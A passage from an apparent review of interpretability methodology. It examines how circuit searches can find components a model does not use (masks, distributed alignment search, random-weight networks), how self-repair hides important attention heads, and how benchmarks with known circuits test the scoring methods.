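Some of the classifications are debatable too. The first audit lists Wang and colleagues' paper on indirect objects as having no test that could have counted against its assumptions. But Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to test whether their circuit was complete, and reported that it failed the test. The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, because readers need to know a paper's assumptions no matter how many papers omit them.

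One objection is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science. An engineer may only want to know which heads to remove to stop a model from flattering its users, not whether those heads are "the mechanism" of flattery. Lin and Liu answer that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and that a paper can describe its results without it. The statement "accuracy fell by 40 points when we removed these heads" requires far fewer assumptions than "these heads produce the behaviour".

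Even on the engineering view, specificity needs to be measured. Someone who removes heads to stop flattery has to know whether the model can still do arithmetic. Li and Subramani raise this concern about editing a model's facts by changing particular weight matrices, since many other behaviours may depend on the same matrices. An engineer can check for damage by running the edited model on other tasks, without deciding what the heads are for.

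## Can a search find a high-scoring circuit the model does not use?

Researchers usually find a circuit by running an algorithm that searches for the components that score best on a task. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of 26, and a search over neurons or connections has far more sets to choose from. Some of these sets may score well for reasons unrelated to how the model does the task. An algorithm that maximises the score can find them even though 1,000 random draws almost never will.

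### The best of many candidates

Suppose no set of components has any special connection to a task, and scores differ only by chance. A researcher tries N sets, keeps the best one, and compares it with B new random sets. The highest scorer is equally likely to be any of the N + B sets, so the chosen circuit beats every random set with probability

N / (N + B).

With a million candidates and 1,000 random sets, this probability is 99.9%. The researcher would then almost always report p = 1 / 1,001, even though there was nothing to find. A fair comparison would also search among random sets and compare the best results of the two searches.

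Testing a circuit on new sentences solves part of the problem, because a circuit that scored well by luck on particular sentences will score lower on others. Huang tested the selected heads on held-out prompts for this reason. But ablation also changes the network, and a search can find an ablation that makes the network good at the task. The resulting circuit will keep its high score on new sentences even if the intact network never worked that way.

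### Ablations that cancel out

Suppose a model's logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than its logit for "John". Outside the circuit, component P raises this difference by 4 and component Q lowers it by 4.

| Ablated components | Mary's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 |
| P | −0.5 |
| Q | 7.5 |
| P and Q | 3.5 |

The keep-only test ablates both, so the circuit gets a perfect score. The explanation would imply that neither component matters, although removing P alone reverses the answer. A search for small, accurate circuits will tend to leave out such pairs. The search doesn't need pairs that cancel exactly, because it can combine partial effects from thousands of components until they add up to the right answer.

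### Learning a mask

OpenAI researchers used a powerful search of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream.

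The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1. A node with a positive number stays on, and the algorithm fixes every other node at its average activation over the training data. The full set of on/off choices is a mask. The algorithm adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

task error + λ × number of nodes kept,

where λ is the penalty for each node. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, because a small change in the number usually changes nothing, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The procedure is much like training a network, except that it changes which nodes are on and leaves the weights alone.

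Two further steps help circuits reach the target error. The researchers rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits, though they wrote that they weren't sure whether this was principled in general. They also tuned the search settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated importance did.

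At equal task error, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The researchers checked that the circuits worked when every other node was set to its average value, and that ablating the circuits severely harmed the models. They acknowledge that the circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing.

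One argument for mean ablation is that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for an ablation picked at random, but a search compares a huge number of ablations and keeps the ones that help, so even rare exceptions can end up in the final circuit. The knock-out check doesn't rule this out, because the model may need the same nodes for a different purpose.

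Another of their findings is much harder to attribute to the search. They concluded that one model tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers ablated nothing in this test, so the pruning cannot have created the result.

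### A circuit for a nonsense task

In a replication, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained similar models on simple stories and reproduced most of the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a narrower margin.

The researcher then replaced the correct answers in one of the tasks with nonsensical ones. In the original task, the model reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar error, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model should have no circuit for the nonsense task.

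Cancellation may help explain this. Suppose one node raises the logit of "is" relative to "when" by 2 after male names and lowers it by 2 after female names, and another node does the reverse. The two effects cancel in the intact model, but deleting the second node produces the nonsense answers. A model trained on stories already distinguishes male names from female ones, so the mask only has to connect that distinction to new words.

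Nodes could also change roles after pruning, so someone who studied only the pruned circuits could explain them clearly and still be wrong about the original model. One node responded to female names with negative activations in the pruned model, but to male names with positive activations in the original. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. The circuit for "he" and "she" used a head that attended equally to all tokens, though in the original model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active almost only on names.

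The replication also ran the search 100 times, with random changes to the starting mask and the order of the data, on a task with two names. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The search reached the required error in 77 runs.

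All 77 circuits had looked successful on the data used for the search. The researcher then tested them on sentences in which both people had the same gender. Many gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, as a circuit would if it chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.89 on the original kind of sentence, so it cannot have been relying mainly on the second name.

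These results don't establish how often OpenAI's own circuits are wrong. The replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI used mean ablation. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

The researcher also ablated nodes one at a time and checked whether the circuits contained the 20 nodes whose removal did the most damage. Every circuit examined did poorly, but the result is ambiguous because many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs with no clear pattern, and may only keep other activations in their normal range.

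### Masks on networks with random weights

A mask can make a network perform well above chance even when the network's weights are untrained. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier and noted which weights ended up large. They then reset the network to its random starting weights and kept only the weights at those positions. The untrained network recognised nearly 40% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

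Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy to 80% by keeping only large weights whose sign had stayed the same during training. It reached 86% when they also gave all the remaining weights in a layer the same size while keeping their original signs. Random masks left accuracy at about 10%. A comparison with random masks would therefore have suggested that the selected weights already contained a digit recogniser, although the information about digits came from how they chose the mask. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training.

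Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give a simple argument for why good masks should exist. If each part of a random network has a tiny probability q of performing as well as a trained network, the chance that none of S parts does is roughly

(1 − q)^S.

If q is one in a trillion and there are ten trillion parts to choose from, this chance is about 0.005%. The formula treats the parts as independent, though they overlap, so it gives only a rough estimate. But the number of possible parts grows very fast with the size of the network.

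Their search gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and uses a stand-in gradient much like OpenAI's. In a large image classifier with random weights, it found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained classifier, ResNet-34, and matched its accuracy on a standard set of photographs. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for machine translation. When given word vectors from a trained model, masked transformers with random weights reached 98% of a trained transformer's score on one test and 92% on another.

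These searches had much more freedom than a search for a small circuit. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 290 bits, while a mask over a million weights can hold up to a million bits. The random-weight results therefore don't imply that a search can make a 30-node circuit perform any task. The nonsense task is more direct evidence, since it used the same kind of search and a similarly small circuit.

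### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

A search can also create a misleading result by choosing a direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for a direction that carries a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the model on input B, but copies in the activation's value along that direction from input A. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

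act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where p_A and p_B are the values of the two activations along v. DAS adjusts v until this patch changes the model's answer in the intended way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

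Suppose the network is processing an input of 1, and a researcher patches in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes (2 × 2) + 1 = 5. h₃ hasn't changed, even though the patch seems to have found where the network stores its input. The patch used the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, to activate h₂, which is normally dormant.

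Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Movers in later layers use this signal. An MLP block lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this block and another in the residual stream, then patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders.

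| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name becomes the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect on the block's output. The block turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions have no effect. For the residual stream direction, the researchers removed the part that does not affect where the Name Movers attend. With the disconnected parts removed, the residual stream direction kept most of its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of its.

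Testing on held-out data did not reveal the problem. The test sentences all used names, objects, places and a template that were absent from DAS's training data. DAS did overfit when trained on sentences with only two names, but overfitting does not explain the main result.

They also computed the patch with random weights in place of the MLP block's own weights, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights are enough because they pass along some information about the order of the names, which the patch can turn into a signal for the Name Movers. The patch's success therefore depends on the block's place in the network, and doesn't show that the block learned to produce this signal.

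### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to h₃ in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because these changes to h₂ and h₃ cancel in the output. Patching 5 into 1 along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test removes 80% of the effect of a correct direction.

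This is a sound objection to treating the test as proof. Makelov and colleagues note that choosing different axes would make the suspicious direction in the tiny network look like the one that carries the signal. They argue that changing the axes this way in a real model would mix components that do different jobs, such as attention heads and MLP blocks.

The two groups also disagree about the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues see it as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model gets the task right about 92% of the time. They point out that the logit difference can fall a lot when little has changed. For example, if one of two names goes from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead has halved but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that circuits spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect this large would switch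 the answer.

The reply is more convincing on factual recall. The original experiment trained a direction to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may simply make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

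That advice wouldn't have changed the indirect object result, which already came from held-out sentences. The experiment with random weights doesn't depend on the disputed test or on the meaning of "illusion", so it still strongly supports the narrower claim that a successful patch is not enough to show where a model does a computation. Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that works well, and Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there because information cannot bypass it. Atticus Geiger, who helped write the reply, is also a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

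### Making the search harder to fool

In the 100 pruning runs, shifted data (sentences with two people of the same gender) separated the circuits that behaved like the model from those that didn't, which ordinary held-out data would not have done. But a researcher has to think of a shift that separates the possible strategies. The researcher also needs to compare the circuit's answers with the intact model's, because a circuit that gets a sentence right when the model gets it wrong is unfaithful too.

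Freezing the normalisation removes another way to get a high score. A transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the final logits. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the model divides by 10 to get 0.5. A circuit with only 5 of these nodes adds 0.5, but if pruning has shrunk the stream so that the divisor is 1, the result is still 0.5. The circuit then appears to match the full model with a tenth of the nodes. If the divisor were frozen at 10, its value in the intact model, the result would be 0.05.

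In the replication, freezing the divisors led to much larger circuits at the same error, so the earlier circuits had probably benefited from this amplification. On the two-name task, freezing made circuits in the larger model more faithful on same-gender sentences, but made circuits in a smaller model less faithful. The researcher tuned the search once for each model and task and used those settings for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

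A commenter on the replication suggested ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. If the circuit is right, the choice of subset shouldn't matter. In the example with P and Q, ablating each with a probability of one half gives the four leads in the table equally often. Their average is still 3.5, so the researcher has to measure the gap from the intact model on each run before averaging. That gap averages 2 logits, which exposes the problem.

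An adversary is a stricter test than random choice because it searches for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. It would quickly find that ablating P alone reverses the answer. But the commenter warned that an unrestricted adversary can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each randomly raise or lower Mary's lead by 0.01 on any given sentence. An adversary that can choose again for each sentence will ablate the roughly 500 nodes that raise the lead, which lowers it by 5 and reverses the answer.

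The commenter proposed making the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of sentences. With 100 sentences, most of the noise averages out, and the adversary can lower the average lead by only about 0.4. The adversary can still exploit P, which helps on every sentence. The commenter based the idea on experience with a different method and did not test it on these pruned circuits, so how well it would work on them is unknown.

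### Running the same search on a control

These changes don't show how good a result the search can produce when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring this by running the entire analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to social emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

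In a similar demonstration, the paper reports that a small classifier could use the activations of a BERT model with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive. The paper also argues that the risk of a false discovery grows with the number of explanations a method can choose from. That makes a learned mask riskier than a ranking of 144 heads.

Besides using random weights as a control, a researcher can reset a single block or use a partly trained copy of the model. Each control tests something different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". A search can reuse a trained model's many useful features for a new task, as the nonsense task showed, and an untrained model has fewer of these features.

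Nonsense tasks keep those features in place, so they are a stricter control. With this control, the fairest statistic is the size of the circuit needed to reach a fixed error. For example, the real task might need 10 nodes and the nonsense task 30.

One nonsense task is too few for a useful p-value, but more are easy to create. The replication used five male and five female names, which can be divided into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways. Leaving out the real division and its reverse gives 250 nonsense tasks, in which "he" follows an arbitrary set of names. If the real task needed a smaller circuit than each of 19 of these, p would be 0.05. This comparison would test whether the model groups the names by gender, while the task with "is" and "when" tests whether it connects gender to the right words.

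The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. Each control needs the same tuning as the real task, or the real circuit will have an unfair advantage. With 256 pruning runs per task, as in OpenAI's work, 19 controls would take 4,864 runs.

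## Why can removing an important component do little?

Ablation can also miss components that the model uses. Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary" to the output. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 in the intact model and 0.5 when both heads are removed. The effect of removing only one head depends on how the two work together.

| Heads removed | Drop if either head is enough | Drop if both heads are needed |
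|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Joint drop minus the sum of the single drops | +3.0 | −3.0 |

If either A or B is enough on its own, comparing their single effects with a random baseline makes a researcher more likely to dismiss them. Most heads have some small effect, so removing one random head might lower the difference by 0.05 on average. Removing only A or only B would lower it by less, so a researcher who ranked heads by their single effects would discard both as less important than a typical head. The baseline becomes useful once the researcher removes A and B together and compares the drop of 3.0 with the drop from random pairs, which might be 0.1. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the single-head results don't show which pair to test.

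If the model needs both heads, single ablations overstate the heads' combined effect instead. The two single drops add up to 6.0, but removing both heads together causes a drop of only 3.0. Treating each single drop as that head's share of the behaviour would attribute 200% of the behaviour to the pair.

The last row of the table distinguishes the two arrangements, and its value would be zero for heads that contribute independently. In Kousar and Zia's MambaVision experiments, removing components as a group did several times as much damage as the single removals added together, which matches the first arrangement.

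### Self-repair

A component that compensates for a removed one may not have been doing the same job in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that wrote directly to the output after the knock-out, and selected eight "Backup Name Movers". Before the knock-out, four of these closely resembled Name Movers, but the others behaved differently. Two of them, for example, attended equally to both names and copied both.

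This is called self-repair, and it happens within a single run of the network:

1. In the intact model, a head adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the right answer's logit by, say, 0.5. This is the head's direct effect.
2. The researcher ablates the head, so the stream loses that vector.
3. Later components read the changed stream and produce different outputs.
4. The final logit reflects both the loss and the later changes.

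Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate when one layer's attention output is removed. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. In their examples, an attention layer shortly after the removed one contributed more than usual, and later MLP blocks that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout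 therefore can't be the general explanation for this compensation, though Wang and colleagues had suspected that it caused backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while running models on ordinary text. In several model families, the model partly made up for the loss of many later-layer heads, but the amount of this repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it more than made up for the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They argue that partial repair can push borderline heads in or out of a circuit but rarely hides the most important ones, because importance is very unevenly distributed among heads. A random baseline doesn't correct for repair, since the amount can differ between two heads with equal direct effects.

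Removing an important head can also do no more damage than removing a control head if the network repairs the damage or other heads do the same job. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. On average across layers, removing these heads did more damage than removing control heads. But for heads in early layers, the two effects were indistinguishable by the final layers.

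### What does the repairing?

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number. If the divisor falls from S to S′, and no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

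The size of this repair depends on the measure used. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the same 2% increase would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5.

Removing a component can also do little because a later component was suppressing part of its effect. Suppose component P raises a logit by x, and a later component N responds to P by lowering the same logit by 0.7x. Removing P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

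McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that two heads in GPT-2 small suppress "Mary" in the indirect object task because earlier heads already predict it. When the Name Movers are removed, these two heads have little left to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" less. This accounts for 39% of the repair, and most of the rest comes from backup heads, which use a different mechanism.

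The reason backup heads exist is less clear. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and that many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. A later head that can copy names would then do so only if no earlier head already had. An experiment of theirs supports this idea: when they fed the backup heads the stream that the Name Movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. However, the network doesn't seem to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, which is evidence against the idea.

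Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured each later component's contribution to the right verdict. It roughly followed a straight line:

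contribution = own + γλ.

A negative γ means that the component opposes the main neurons all along, which can make a backup look inactive. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the component's contribution is 0 in the intact model and rises to 1 when λ reaches 0, with no change in how the component works.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven slopes were negative. This is strong evidence against a sudden switch, but other smooth curves could also fit. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked in the larger models.

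Layers often counteract each other even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Removing part of one layer may therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 lacks this pattern but still shows self-repair, so the pattern can't be the only cause of self-repair.

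### Repair in larger models

In Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, larger models repaired less of a similar loss. The researchers removed heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models, choosing the number of heads so that the loss of direct contribution was about 0.8 logits in each. They then divided the response into parts:

drop in logit difference = contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − normalisation.

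| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Other components | Normalisation | Drop that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

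In the three smaller models, the score ended slightly above its normal value, so a researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that these heads do nothing or lower the score. In the larger models, 54–68% of the loss reached the output, so the same experiment would show that the heads matter.

The source of the repair also varied between models. In the 410M model, it was mostly released suppression. In the 1B model, it was almost entirely other components, and a single head supplied most of the positive response from attention. Gupta and colleagues tested only indirect objects, and model size alone can't explain how much repair occurs, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole attention layers on factual prompts.

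### Components that push against the right answer

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 small are useful on other text, although they look harmful on the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and", where earlier components predict a repeat of "love". One of the heads detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text. In the sentence about Mary and John, repeating an earlier name is correct, so the same suppression lowers the score.

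If a researcher ranks components by how much removing them lowers the score, a head whose removal raises the score will rank below components whose removal has no effect. A comparison with random ablations should therefore count large effects in either direction.

Averaging can also hide a component's effect. A head that raises Mary's lead by 2 on half of the sentences and lowers it by 2 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Averaging the absolute effects gives 2, but it also turns noise into a positive number, so the researcher has to compute the random baseline the same way.

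Adding a negative component to a circuit also lowers its faithfulness score. Suppose four components contribute 3, −2, 1.5 and 0.5 to a total lead of 3, and the lead is zero without them. Adding them in order of absolute size gives faithfulness scores of 1.0, 0.33, 0.83 and 1.0. Someone who stopped after the first component would report a perfect score for a circuit that omits most of the mechanism. Adding the positive components first gives 1.0, 1.5, 1.67 and 1.0, so the score rises above 1.0 and returns to it only when the negative component is added.

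### A null result in a model of cells

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention heads in Geneformer encode which genes regulate which. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then removed the top-ranked ones.

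The test was to predict which genes change when an experimenter suppresses a particular gene, across 280 experiments. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a changed gene ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.704 |
| Top 5 regulatory heads | 0.704 |
| Top 50 regulatory heads | 0.701 (not significant) |
| Bottom 5 heads | 0.706 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
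| MLP blocks in layers 13–15 | 0.704 |
| MLP block in layer 8, chosen at random | 0.699 |

The drops for the random heads and for layer 8 were tiny but statistically significant, which shows that the test can detect damage. Removing the top-ranked heads also changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing random heads did, so the ablation itself worked.

The result supports only the conclusion that agreement with the database did not identify heads on which this score depends, not that the model ignores those heads. Kendiukhov attributes the result to redundancy spread across the network, but showing that would require finding a larger group whose joint removal destroys the ability. The prediction task may also not need knowledge of gene regulation. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies gives an AUROC of 0.881, and combining such simple features with attention brought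 no improvement.

The test may have been unable to detect some of the ablations. The intact score of 0.704 equals the one that Kendiukhov reports for predictions read from the attention weights in layer 13. If the ablation test used those same weights, removing MLP blocks from layer 13 onwards could not have changed the score, because the model computes the weights before it reaches those blocks. Removing any top-ranked heads in later layers could not have changed it either, whereas most random heads would come from earlier layers. The layer 8 result would then show only that the test detects damage done before layer 13. A fairer comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones.

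Kendiukhov also acknowledges that no positive control shows the method recovering a known regulatory mechanism. Without one, a null result could be due to the limits of the test rather than to the model.

### Measuring what single ablations miss

Several methods can reveal effects that redundancy or self-repair hides. The table gives the number of ablated runs each method needs per sentence for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

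| Method | Ablated runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 144 | Heads with duplicates or backups |
| Remove a chosen group | 1 per group | Backups outside the group |
| Remove every pair | 10,296 | Sets of three or more interchangeable heads |
| Measure direct effects | 0 | Heads that act through other heads |
| Remove each head with later components frozen | 144 | Any role the head plays through the frozen components |
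| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | about 143,000 | Whether heads are interchangeable or jointly needed |

Ablating a group of components takes little compute, but the researcher has to know which components belong together. Removing the Name Movers as a group still lowered performance by only 5%, because the group didn't include the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* helps find such missing components by measuring each remaining head's effect after the known ones are removed. This takes 141 further runs if the known ones are the three Name Movers. Ablating larger groups also disturbs the network more, but it doesn't always do more damage. Shi and colleagues found this when they replaced the whole model's activations.

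A researcher can calculate a head's direct effect without ablation, by measuring how much its output adds to the logits in one intact run. This counts the Name Movers' full contribution, whether or not they have backups. But it misses almost all of the contribution of the heads that steer the Name Movers' attention. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effects.

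Freezing later components at their normal outputs prevents them from repairing the damage. Gupta and colleagues froze only the main backup and suppressing heads, so the rest of the network could still respond. In the 12B model, this raised the drop from 0.58 to 1.02, more than the 0.85 removed. In the 2.8B model, the drop was 1.77, twice the amount removed. Partial freezing can therefore overstate a head's importance, presumably because it blocks helpful responses but not harmful ones. To limit repair by normalisation specifically, Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the stream's size the most.

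Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, average a component's effect over every possible order of removal. If v(S) is the drop after removing a set S of the n components, the value for component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that excludes i. When either A or B is enough, removing A costs 0 if it goes first and 3.0 if it goes second, so its value is 1.5. When both are needed, the costs are 3.0 and 0, and the value is again 1.5. The credit now adds up to the joint effect, but the value can't tell the two arrangements apart.

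In simulated data where Kendiukhov knew the true interactions, Shapley estimates correlated with the true ranking at 0.789, compared with 0.412 for single-component estimates. The simulation used the study's own theoretical assumptions, so the advantage may be smaller in real networks.

An exact calculation for 144 heads would need about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Sampling random removal orders makes the calculation feasible, but on average half of the other heads are already gone when a given head is removed. The model probably can't do the task in that state, so much of the average would come from a network that no longer works. Restricting the calculation to a few candidate heads avoids this because the rest of the model stays intact. The three Name Movers and eight backups, for example, have only 2,048 subsets.

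A check that takes less compute is to compare a group's joint effect with the sum of its members' single effects, as in the opening example. Kendiukhov did this for 16 comparisons from earlier experiments on single-cell models and found a gap larger than the estimated error in 10 of them. The median lower bound on the gap was 72.5% of the total effect. A gap near zero is weaker evidence that single effects are reliable, because interchangeable pairs and jointly needed pairs in the same group shift the gap in opposite directions and can cancel out.

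## Do the scores work when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows the complete circuit for any task in a trained language model, so researchers can't check directly whether the circuit with the best score is the right one. But they can build networks with known circuits and check whether those circuits score best. They can also compute scores for networks and dictionaries that have learned little, where a high score would suggest that the scoring method is unreliable.

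### Networks with a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Miller and colleagues tested a program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. It sets the weights of an MLP block to compute the marks, and the weights of a head in the next layer to average them by attending equally to all positions so far. There is no training, so the circuit is known exactly. Circuits of this kind had the ideal properties that Shi and colleagues tested for, while circuits from ordinary training had them only in part.

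Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features share dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic networks to contain a planted circuit. They matched each step of a program to particular heads and MLP blocks in a new transformer, which also had spare components, and trained it with three penalties:

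- The transformer's answer on an ordinary input is wrong.
- The researchers replace one of the program's variables with its value from another input, make the same swap in the matching component, and the two outputs differ.
- The researchers swap the activation of a *spare* component, and the transformer no longer gives the right answer.

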